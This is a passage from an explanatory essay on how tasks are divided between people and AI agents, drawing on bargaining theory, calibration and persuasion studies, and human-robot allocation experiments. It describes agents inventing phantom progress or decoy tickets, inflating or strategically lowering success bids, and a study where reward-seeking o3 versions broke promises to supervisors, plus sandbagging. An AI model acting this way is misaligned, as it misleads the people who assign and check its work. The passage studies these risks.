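A *decoy* is an invented task that the liar can produce on demand, for instance by writing the extra letter. Being able to produce it helps when the couriers draw lots for who does the whole round, since B may be chosen and ask for the letter. In an example with a network of streets, A's own round has length 6, B's has length 4 and a joint round has length 7. Honest bargaining gives each an expected gain of 1.5. A then adds a decoy at an address its own route already passes, which makes the joint round appear to have length 9.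 A's chance of having to do the joint round falls from 64% to 61%, and if A is chosen, it skips the decoy. A's expected gain rises to 1.72, while B's drops to 0.5. To try this, A doesn't need to know B's list, only that A's own round is longer than B's.

Whether a negotiator can gain by lying depends on the kind of deal. The table applies when doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately.

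| Lie | Each side gets fixed tasks | One side, drawn by lot, does everything |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a task | Can pay | Never pays |
| Phantom | Can pay if tasks affect each other's cost | A large enough penalty deters it, because the other side may ask for the task |
| Decoy | Can pay if tasks affect each other's cost | Can pay, unless a new task never adds more work to a longer list than to a shorter one |

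*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* finds the same pattern for draws among more than two agents.

In a team, the person can lie as easily as the agent. A programmer who already has to study the payment code this week might hide this. The programmer then seems to gain little from a swap, so the agent offers better terms, and the programmer gets the payment bugs, which take little extra time after that reading. An agent could use a phantom by falsely reporting that it is halfway through a scan of the login code, which makes the login tasks look like a natural addition to its work. It could use a decoy by opening a ticket to tidy up that code, which is work someone could really do even if nobody needs it.

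Decoys probably deserve the most attention, because a language model can write dozens of plausible tickets in minutes. An agent could gain the same advantage without intending to deceive anyone, by opening tickets freely and then grouping tasks by subject.

Drawing lots for a whole week's work would remove some of these incentives, but it would waste the differences in ability that make a mixed team useful. The results also depend on both sides knowing how much effort any set of tasks takes each of them. According to the forum post *lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem*, if this information is private too, there seems to be no principled way to get rid of liars, though people can punish a partner who exploits them if they will bargain with that partner again.

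### What an agent loses if there is no deal

Most AI agents have no tasks until someone assigns them. In the theory, $T_k$ is then empty and has zero cost, so the agent's gain is $-c(D_k)$. Any share of the work leaves it worse off than no deal, so it should refuse all work. Real agents accept work, so something outside the theory must lead them to, such as their training, their instructions or a fee paid to their maker.

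The fee is the easiest to analyse. If the talks fail, the agent's process simply stays idle, but its maker loses a sale. Suppose that running the agent on a job costs the maker $k$ dollars and the firm's best alternative costs $v$. At a price $p$ the firm gains $v - p$ and the maker gains $p - k$. The product of the gains is largest halfway between the two costs:

$$p = \frac{v + k}{2}.$$

Suppose the maker's cost is \$100. If the firm's own staff could do the job for \$1,000, the price is \$550. If a rival agent would do it for \$200, the price falls to \$150. If the staff who knew the job have left, no rival agent can read the firm's records, and an outside contractor would charge \$5,000, the price rises to \$2,550 for the same work. The maker could also take its larger share by asking for more tasks, wider access to data or lighter checking.

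Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that each side can finish its own tasks alone, like two neighbours who discuss sharing the school run. If the neighbours don't agree, each drives their own children and is no worse off than before. The theory doesn't cover a firm that can't get the job done without the agent. A hospital whose only working rota system belongs to the other side, for example, can't credibly walk away. A firm's bargaining position therefore depends on keeping a working alternative, such as trained staff or a second supplier.

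Because an agent has no work of its own, it also doesn't need to hurry. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between language models and varied how patient their instructions told them to be. This setting accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains, although the best setting depended on the model and its role. Whoever writes an agent's instructions can freely choose how patient it is, but a programmer with a deadline can't freely choose their own patience. The models agreed in 98.9% of cases, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost 21–34% of the largest possible gain to the delay.

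A fallback also loses some of its value once the other side knows how weak it is. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. Those models are now well out of date, but if a firm tells its agent which tasks it could least do without, the agent may still reveal this to the other side.

### How well people hold their own

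So far both sides have judged offers only by what they stand to gain. A language model can also argue for its offer, and does so very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first published in June and since extended) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

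The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had paid time to prepare and could earn bonuses, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence.

Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it made only about 12 claims and tied with debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

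A limit on message length could therefore make bargaining with an agent fairer, though the agent would remain persuasive, since those trained debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points. A person also can't judge how hard an agent is bargaining from how friendly it sounds. MIT Sloan's *4 new studies about agentic AI* describes a competition in which several hundred negotiation experts wrote instructions for bots. Warm bots were more likely to reach a deal, but they also needed some dominance to get much out of it.

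Could a person bring an AI of their own? Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested three ways of doing so with 243 people in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that had a different private value for each of them. On each turn, one player offered a swap and the other two accepted or declined. Every group played three games, each with a different form of help from the same Gemini model, and players could ignore the help on any turn:

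- An *Advisor* suggested a move, which the player could change.
- A *Coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A *Delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

More players said they would choose the Advisor for another game (44%) than the Delegate (19%), the Coach (15%) or no AI (21%). But groups gained the most with the Delegate. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain. Groups with the Delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more than that, compared with 2.6 more with the Coach and 0.6 more with the Advisor. Even the Delegate's effect is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons.

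Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players with the Advisor changed 29% of the offers they had asked it for, reducing them more often than increasing them. Only 30.5% of players with the Coach changed an offer after its feedback, and players with the Coach stuck to 96% of their decisions to accept or decline.

But the filter can't be the whole explanation. Trades that began with an AI offer were about as valuable in Advisor games as in Delegate games, and about as many went through. The difference came from the trades that players proposed by hand, which were better in Delegate games. Good AI offers may have raised everybody's standards, or stronger bargainers may have chosen to play those games by hand. Time pressure probably mattered too, since the model used about ten of the sixty seconds in each turn, leaving players less time to consider its advice.

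People who send an agent to bargain for them may also not know how well it did. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees without anyone approving the deals. Some people had a strong model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the strong model got \$2.68 more as a seller and paid \$2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of \$12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker one's deals. Telling an agent to haggle aggressively had no detectable effect on prices, so a person with a weaker model could not easily make up the difference through instructions.

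None of these experiments studied bargaining over who does which task. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and small donations, and noted that experienced negotiators might do better than the persuaders they tested. In Zhu and colleagues' game, people bargained with each other and the AI only helped. Lou and colleagues found a similar gap in the wider research on human-AI teams, where researchers have mostly given AI fixed roles and overlooked negotiation.

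An agent that argues at length for a task could probably win more agreement than its case deserves. The programmer may have some protection, because the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), and most programmers know their own work better than survey participants know British policy. The AI's influence on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this offers less protection because an agent may finish a task within a day of winning it.

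The chip game is weaker evidence about whether people should follow an AI's advice on their share of the work. The experimenters set the value of every chip, so players who overrode good advice usually did worse. A login page has no such fixed value for a programmer who wants to learn the framework, so the programmer may be right to ignore advice based only on time.

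## Whether an agent's bid can be believed

An agent that claims a 90% chance of building a working login page may be wrong about its own ability, or it may have a reason to misreport its best estimate. The programmer can't easily tell which, because in both cases the agent might succeed only 60% of the time. Past results can correct an honest mistake, but an agent that gains from winning tasks may adjust its claims in response to the correction.

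### What agents know about their own ability

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on whether models misjudge their own abilities. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 Python tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. The models then attempted the tasks in a separate step. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models overestimated less, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

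Most models could still predict better than chance which tasks they would solve. This ability is separate from calibration. An agent that claims a 60% chance of success on every task and solves 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its bids don't help anyone decide which tasks to give it. Another agent might claim 95% for the tasks it will solve and 90% for those it will fail. It is badly overconfident, but a manager who knows its record can use its bids because they separate the two groups perfectly.

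In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts, one at a time, and the model could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned \$1 and a wrong one cost \$1. The model saw the result of every contract it accepted before the next offer. The tasks were chosen so that the model had an even chance of solving each one.

An agent that accepts everything therefore earns nothing on average:

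$$0.5 \times \$1 + 0.5 \times (-\$1) = 0.$$

Declining every task also earns nothing, and deciding by coin toss earns nothing on average. To make a profit, an agent has to accept a larger share of the tasks it can solve than of those it can't. If it accepts a share $h$ of the solvable tasks and a share $f$ of the others, its average profit per contract is $(h-f)/2$ dollars. An agent with perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, or \$4.50 over nine contracts. One that accepts 80% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the others would average \$1.80 over the same nine.

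GPT-4.1 barely changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. It earned more because it became more cautious and so used its existing judgement better. It got no better at telling which tasks it could solve, and its stated confidence fell only a little.

Barkan and colleagues found that all the models decided fairly rationally given their own estimates of success. Each accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined the rest. The bad decisions came mainly from inflated estimates. This is encouraging for bidding, since better estimates should lead to better decisions. But even after repeated failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

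In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software repairs, taking up to 70 actions on each, such as running a command or editing a file. After every action, the model estimated its chance of success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this test, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. A team therefore can't rely on an agent to realize halfway through a task that it should hand it back.

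An agent also costs more to run if it discovers late that it can't do a task. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents faced tasks that their tools could not complete. Those that carried on and failed used 2.3 to 5 times as much text as those that stopped early, and model makers usually charge by the amount of text.

Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models with people, who also misjudge their own ability. They also turned off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task when it was only meant to predict whether it could. An agent bidding for real work might be allowed to reason before it bids.

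### Confidence before, during and after the work

An agent bids before it starts the work, but a team can ask for a new estimate later. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made at different stages of 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, running on the same model as the agent that did the work, made the estimates. The table shows the average estimates during and after the work.

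| Model | Actual success | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | Reviewing the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The 77% predicted success rate, compared with an actual rate of 22%, comes from a review of finished work, so the gap does not measure the error in a bid, which is made before the work starts. Gemini's bids would have been further off, because its estimates before the work averaged 99%.

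For all three models, estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the final reviews did, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success beforehand because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing tidy code, but the code failed.

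Estimates usually fell during the work, but they fell about as much for tasks that succeeded as for tasks that failed. Opus was too pessimistic three quarters of the way through. Barkan and colleagues saw confidence rise in the Claude Sonnet models. The difference may be because their agents judged their own progress, whereas here a separate agent read the record.

A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

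Later studies give little reason to think that models automatically know themselves better as they become more capable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour in tests of capability, flattery, discrimination and cheating. Frontier models did not predict their own behaviour significantly better than smaller models did. Given the test questions, they predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, so they seem to know how AI assistants behave in general rather than how they themselves differ.

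A model's confidence is also easy to change from outside. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, added one sentence to the end of a model's reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer" or its opposite, before the model chose between answering alone and calling a tool for help. Across nine open models and two kinds of question, models typically called the tool about 21 percentage points more often after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one. For the larger DeepSeek and MiniMax models, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

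Yet only 42% of the models' changes to their decisions suited what the model could do alone, about 2 points better than changing decisions at random. A cautious tone in an agent's instructions could therefore make it bid for fewer tasks without making it better at choosing which ones to leave.

### Why the highest claim is usually too high

Overconfidence can send a task to the wrong team member. In the earlier example, the agent's tests took 20 minutes including checking, while the person needed 60 minutes to write them. Suppose that if the agent fails, the person has to write them after all. With a chance of success $p$, the expected time is

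$$20 + 60(1-p).$$

This is about 34 minutes at the claimed 77%, so the agent should get the task, but it is about 67 minutes at the actual 22%, so the person should have done it from the start.

Competition makes the error larger, even among agents that are right on average. Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of success, but each claims 50%, 60% or 70% with equal probability. The chance that at least one of them claims 70% is

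$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%.$$

The highest of the five claims averages 68.6%, but the winner still succeeds only 60% of the time. Economists call this overestimate the *winner's curse*, and it grows as more agents bid, because an unusually high claim becomes more likely.

When abilities differ, the task can also go to a worse agent. If one agent claims a 75% success rate and achieves 70%, and another claims 90% and achieves 50%, choosing the higher claim lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points. A human programmer who accurately bids 75% would also lose to the second agent every time.

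### Correcting claims with records and penalties

The simplest fix is to rely on the agent's record instead of its claim. If the agent claimed about a 90% chance of success on each of 20 similar tasks and succeeded on 12, the team can treat its next claim of 90% as 60%. This estimate is rough, because with only 20 tasks the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A new version of the model may also make the old record useless.

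An agent's record covers only the tasks it has won, so an agent that bids only for easy work gets an excellent record, which then helps it win harder work. Grouping the record by type of task reduces this problem but leaves fewer tasks in each group.

A team can also penalise inaccurate claims. The *Brier score* does this by squaring the difference between the stated chance $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

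$$\text{Brier score} = (p-o)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A claim of 90% scores 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If the agent believes that its true chance is $q$, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The agent's claim affects only $(p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p=q$, so the agent gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating what it believes. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. An agent that believes it has a 60% chance can expect a score of 0.24 if it claims 60%, and 0.33 if it claims 90%.

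Without squaring, the penalty would be the distance between the claim and the outcome. An agent with a 60% chance of success would then expect a penalty of 0.48 if it claimed 60% but 0.40 if it claimed 100%, so it would do best by exaggerating as much as possible.

It is harder to get an agent to state its chance of success honestly when the claim also decides who gets the task. Suppose winning is worth 1 point to the agent, the penalty is a multiple $k$ of its Brier score, and a losing bidder gets no score because it never does the task. The agent believes its chance is 60% but has to claim 70% to win, which makes its expected penalty $0.25k$. If $k$ is 3, the agent gains a quarter of a point by exaggerating. If $k$ is 5, it would lose points by exaggerating, but it would also lose points if it won with an honest claim of 60%, because the expected penalty would be 1.2 points. For a task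 with a 95% chance, the expected penalty for an honest claim is 0.24 points. A penalty strong enough to prevent the exaggeration therefore also discourages the agent from bidding on uncertain tasks.

An agent can avoid being scored on a claim by losing the auction. One way to prevent this is to award a few tasks at random and score only the claims made on those, provided the agent can't tell which tasks they are. Some of these tasks will go to the wrong agent or person, so this method would suit low-stakes tasks whose results can be undone.

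Penalizing an agent after a task doesn't help if the agent doesn't respond to penalties, so researchers have also rewarded accurate predictions during training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a small agent with a reward based on the Brier score. Before training, the agent put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the start of every task in one test, although it succeeded on only about 20% of them. Always claiming 20% would have improved its average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16, but wouldn't have shown which tasks it was more likely to complete.

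Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to choose, before answering a maths or science question, between solving it and passing it to a stronger model. Rewarding correct choices worked best. One model trained this way chose correctly on 88% of maths questions, compared with 79% when it learned from a stronger model's written explanations. The rewarded models also kept their problem-solving ability. Models trained simply to output the correct choice kept only about a third of their ability on maths, which was part of what they were supposed to assess.

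However, the trained choice is less demanding than a bid. Yang and colleagues counted a maths question as solvable if the model got it right in at least one of five attempts. A programmer who gives an agent a single attempt needs to know how likely that attempt is to work.

### An auction with corrected bids

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, put the correction inside the auction. A planner splits a question into steps, and each model states its confidence that it can do a step. The system doesn't take this figure at face value. It finds similar tasks in a collection of public benchmarks and adjusts the claim to match how often such claims were right there. If $\hat{p}$ is the adjusted chance and $C$ is a cost between 0 and 1 that combines price and speed, the model's bid is

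$$\hat{p}^{\gamma} - \beta C.$$

Each model's bid is its adjusted chance raised to the power $\gamma$, minus $\beta$ times its cost, and the highest bid wins. The exponent $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a lower value shrinks the differences between high chances. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5, one model has an adjusted chance of 81% and a cost of 0.8, and a second has 64% and a cost of 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bids are 0.82 and 0.79, so the first model wins. With $\beta = 0.5$, they are 0.50 and 0.75, so the second wins.

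Zhou and colleagues ran the auction with and without the adjustment. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Best single model | Auction with raw claims | Auction with adjusted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Mixed academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Questions about scientific papers (SPIQA, strict score) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
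| Maths with pictures (MathVision) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With raw claims, the auction did worse than one model working alone on four of the five tests, an example of the winner's curse. With adjusted claims, it did better on all five, most clearly on questions about scientific papers, where one model was better at finding the right material and the other at reasoning about it.

Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. The competition maths test has only 30 problems, so the gain there is about one problem. On the academic questions, splitting the work into steps raised the score to 70.0 without any auction. Adding the auction raised it to 70.7, and to 71.9 when the system also learned the correct answer after each award. A team gets that feedback only if it can check the work reliably.

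The scientific programming result also shows that the adjustment depends on the work being familiar. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small gain to calibrating on competitive programming, a different kind of coding. Tidying a firm's twenty-year-old payroll code may be even less like the tasks in public benchmarks.

Agora doesn't pay its bidders, so they have little reason to exaggerate on purpose. If an agent gained from winning and learned that the system treated its 90% as 60%, it could start claiming 99%. The system would eventually correct for this using the agent's record, but the agent would win extra tasks until then.

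### When an agent has a reason to misstate its bid

Many AI companies train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. A model may learn to do the task properly or to do whatever it predicts will score well, and its behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader gives high scores for doing the task properly.

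In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run and trained copies on invented documents. The documents taught some copies that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and taught others the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

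A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so further training had made the model more sensitive to the grader. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect. It shifted its behaviour towards what the grader supposedly rewarded by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

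These cheating rates come from o3 versions that had no safety training, not from a product that customers use. Højmark and colleagues also did not test bidding, so applying their results to bids is an inference. An agent that learns to pursue high scores and can choose its tasks has a reason to prefer those that it can easily pass and that somebody will notice. Suppose each passed task scores one point. A spelling fix with a 98% chance of passing is then worth more to the agent than a security repair with a 40% chance, even if the repair matters a hundred times as much to the team. The agent could claim a high chance of passing the spelling fix and a low chance of passing the repair, and the low claim would look like modesty.

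There are reasons to doubt this prediction. In much of training, developers assign the task, so the agent gets little practice in choosing easy ones. Some models also seem to like hard work. *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested. However, a model loses nothing if it fails a hard task it chose in an experiment, whereas a bidding agent with a bad record could lose its next bid.

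An agent's maker or operator can also directly tell it to make false statements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it more often follows an operator's instruction to state something it knows to be untrue when it judges the harm to be low. It might well consider a slightly inflated estimate for a login page harmless. A firm that rents an agent may never see the supplier's instructions, so it should keep its own record of the agent's results.

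An agent that knows its own ability better could also misstate it more effectively on purpose. Barkan and colleagues point out that an AI trying to score below its true ability has to know which questions it can answer, and that an overconfident one would miss its target score by enough for people to notice. The same should hold for bids, since an agent that knows it has a 62% chance of success can claim just enough to beat a rival, but if it believes its chance is 95%, it can't judge as precisely how much to exaggerate. Training agents to judge their ability therefore makes independent records more important.

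### Whether an agent's preferences should count

People often bid for work because they like it, and models also choose some tasks more readily than others. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (*AI Revealed Preferences*, 2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start on the one they picked. The researchers use "preference" to mean only the tendency to choose some tasks over others, and take no position on whether models feel anything.

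In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors, even when the two kinds of work took about the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The measured effect implies that, all else being equal, they would choose such a question over an ordinary one only about one time in seven.

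Wang and colleagues argue that training does not obviously explain these tendencies, since developers want their models to do tedious work. Any of these tendencies could affect a bid. An agent that avoids unwelcome answers might bid low on reviewing a senior colleague's weak design, where the team most needs honesty. An agent that avoids tedium might understate its chance of successfully sorting 500 bug reports. Nobody has yet shown that preferences distort the chances of success that agents state in this way.

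Companies also study preferences as part of *model welfare*, the question of whether things can go well or badly for a model. In tests, Claude Mythos Preview chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 invented ones. The best predictors of its choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task seemed, and it also leaned towards complex tasks that it could explore on its own. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had a mildly positive view of its circumstances. The concern the model raised most often was that its own reports might not be valid, because training could have taught it to answer positively.

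One argument for counting preferences is moral. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) notes that some researchers think it unethical to assume that AI systems lack welfare. If they might have it, letting an agent choose between two equally useful tasks is a precaution that sacrifices little. A practical argument is that a preference may affect the agent's work even if nobody asks about it. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that models put less effort into tasks they disfavour. A team that knows about the preference can check those tasks more carefully.

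One argument against letting agents negotiate is that people want them to do tedious work. If an agent's dislike of tedium counts as much as a person's, the person may end up sorting the bug reports. An agent's preferences are also easy to manufacture. A company that charges by use could train its agent to prefer long, expensive tasks, and a thousand copies would then express the same preference. It is unclear whether each copy should get a vote, but if each did, a small team would always be outvoted.

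A reasonable compromise is to let the agent state its preference separately from its estimates of how likely it is to succeed and how long the task will take. The team could then use the preference to choose between tasks that are otherwise about equally suitable, without letting it change the estimates. The team should ignore a preference against giving bad news, because an agent that would rather not review a weak design may still be the best reviewer available.

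## What happened in experiments when a machine divided the work

A team that distrusts its agents' bids could instead let a program assign the tasks based on information about each member (the "agent assigns" arrangement). Several experiments have compared this with "human assigns", and teams generally performed better when the machine decided. But these machines did not benefit from a larger share of the work, and most of them had better information than a coding agent has about its own chances of success.

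### A robot that assigned Lego kits

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in a small imitation of a factory. A team of three had to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Fetching and inspecting a kit was one job and building it was another, which made 16 jobs in all. The participant and an assistant, played by one of the researchers, could do both kinds of job, but the third member, a wheeled robot, could only fetch.

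Each of the 24 participants worked under three arrangements, in varying order. Under manual allocation, the participant decided who did each job. Under shared allocation, the participant chose their own jobs and the robot divided the rest. Under robot allocation, the robot assigned everything. The robot always decided the order of the jobs, even under manual allocation.

The robot ran a scheduling program. Let $t_{aj}$ be the time that member $a$ needs for job $j$, and let $x_{aj}$ be 1 if that member gets the job and 0 otherwise. The program looked for the division that makes the largest individual workload as small as possible:

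$$\min_x \max_a \sum_j t_{aj}x_{aj}.$$

Minimising the largest workload can give a different answer from minimising total work. Suppose the participant has 300 seconds of work, the robot 240 and the assistant 200. Moving a 40-second job from the participant to the assistant improves the plan even if the assistant needs 50 seconds for it. Total work rises by 10 seconds, but the largest workload falls from 300 seconds to 260.

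The table gives the average times in seconds.

| Who divided the work | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Robot allocation saved 347 seconds compared with manual allocation, but 285 of those came from faster planning. The planning savings would probably shrink with practice, since each participant drew up a full plan only once, and a team that repeats a job can reuse its plan. The 62 seconds saved in assembly, about 11%, are a better measure of how good the robot's plans were. Participants also assembled the model 66 seconds faster in their third trial than in their first, so practice sped up assembly about as much as robot allocation did.

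The robot had excellent data. The researchers timed each participant on every kit in a training round and gave the times to whoever was planning. A programmer whose test fails for no obvious reason has no comparable data, because nobody knows how long the fault will take to find.

In an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign all the tasks themselves. The researchers had expected people to like shared allocation best. One participant explained that "comparing times and planning for three agents was a headache for me". Another liked the robot's plan because the team leader's ego didn't influence it.

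Some participants disagreed. One wrote that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Another wanted to choose their own jobs because some were more fun, even if the team finished a little later. A few suggested letting the robot assign the work and letting people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed. The experiment did not test that option, which is closer to "agent proposes" than any of the three arrangements it did test. Participants may therefore have been rejecting the chore of writing out 16 assignments rather than the authority to change them.

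The participants were also students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes with a robot that did not threaten their jobs. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that factory workers who work with the same robot every day might want more control.

When participants could choose, they kept more work for themselves than the robot would have given them, 12% more under shared allocation and 11% more under manual allocation. The researchers suggest this was due to the *planning fallacy*, in which people underestimate how long they will take and overestimate how long others will. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the participants had everybody's measured times. They may have wanted to be useful, or enjoyed the novelty.

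Whether the partner was a human or a robot also made a difference. In a second experiment with 24 new participants, a human took the robot's place, fetching kits at the robot's speed and pretending to plan with pen and paper while the same program made the plan. Participants who chose their own jobs now took about 11% less work than the program would have given them. They also felt more understood and appreciated by the human than the first group had felt by the robot.

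### What people knew about their own team

A person who no longer plans the work may lose track of it. *Situational awareness* is a person's knowledge of what the team is doing and what will happen next. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) measured it in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*. They used the Lego task again, but each of their 20 participants worked under only one of the three arrangements. Participants had three minutes to study the finished plan. About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenter stopped everything without warning and asked them what each team member had done, was doing and would do.

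The score counts errors. If a participant names the set of jobs $R$ for a team member and the correct set is $C$, the number of errors is

$$|R \setminus C| + |C \setminus R|.$$

The first term counts jobs the participant wrongly named, and the second counts jobs they left out. Someone who thinks the assistant is building kit D when it is building kit A therefore makes two errors. The table gives the average total for the whole team.

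| Who divided the work | Errors about current jobs | Errors about past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Participant and robot | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |

When the robot allocated the jobs, people made about three times as many errors about current jobs as under shared allocation, and more than twice as many about past jobs as under manual allocation. Each group had only about seven people, so the other differences could easily be chance, and it is unclear whether shared allocation protects awareness. People who chose their own jobs knew what was happening at that moment but remembered the past almost as badly as those who chose nothing.

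Participants who had made the whole plan were also more confident that they knew what the team was doing and had done. This is mildly reassuring, because people who realise they have lost track can look things up before stepping in.

People knew less about the team's work after studying a finished plan for three minutes than after making one. Under "agent proposes", a programmer who approves an agent's division of twelve tasks may be in a similar position. But the participants couldn't change the robot's plan, so they had less reason to examine it than a programmer who can reject the agent's.

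Gombolay and colleagues advise leaving authority with the person if they will probably have to step in, or if poor awareness would be costly. Otherwise they would let the robot decide. The times from the earlier experiment give a rough idea of where the line falls. Suppose that the robot breaks down in a share $q$ of jobs, and that a person who has lost track then needs $L$ extra seconds to take over. Compared with manual allocation, robot allocation saves time on average if

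$$qL < 347.$$

If the robot breaks down once in 20 jobs, its advantage disappears when the extra delay, $L$, reaches almost two hours. Compared with shared allocation, the robot saves only 122 seconds, so the limit falls to about 41 minutes. Neither experiment measured $L$, since no participant had to take over. Time may also be the wrong measure. Gombolay and colleagues attribute hundreds of aviation deaths to a loss of situational awareness among people operating highly automated systems.

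Two further experiments, with 18 people each, tested what makes people content with a robot's plan. Participants preferred a robot that gave them the type of job they liked, which for 14 of the 18 in the first experiment was building. They also tended to think better of the robot when it gave them more work. In the second experiment, the researchers varied the type and amount of work separately, and people wanted both the jobs they liked and more work. A machine that gave people only their favorite jobs could therefore disappoint them if it left them idle.

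People who were busy with jobs they liked also felt more strongly that the team was working as fast as possible, although all the schedules took about the same time. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to performance. Similarly, in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who were more comfortable delegating to AI ended their session much more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid.

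### An agent that learned its partner's skills

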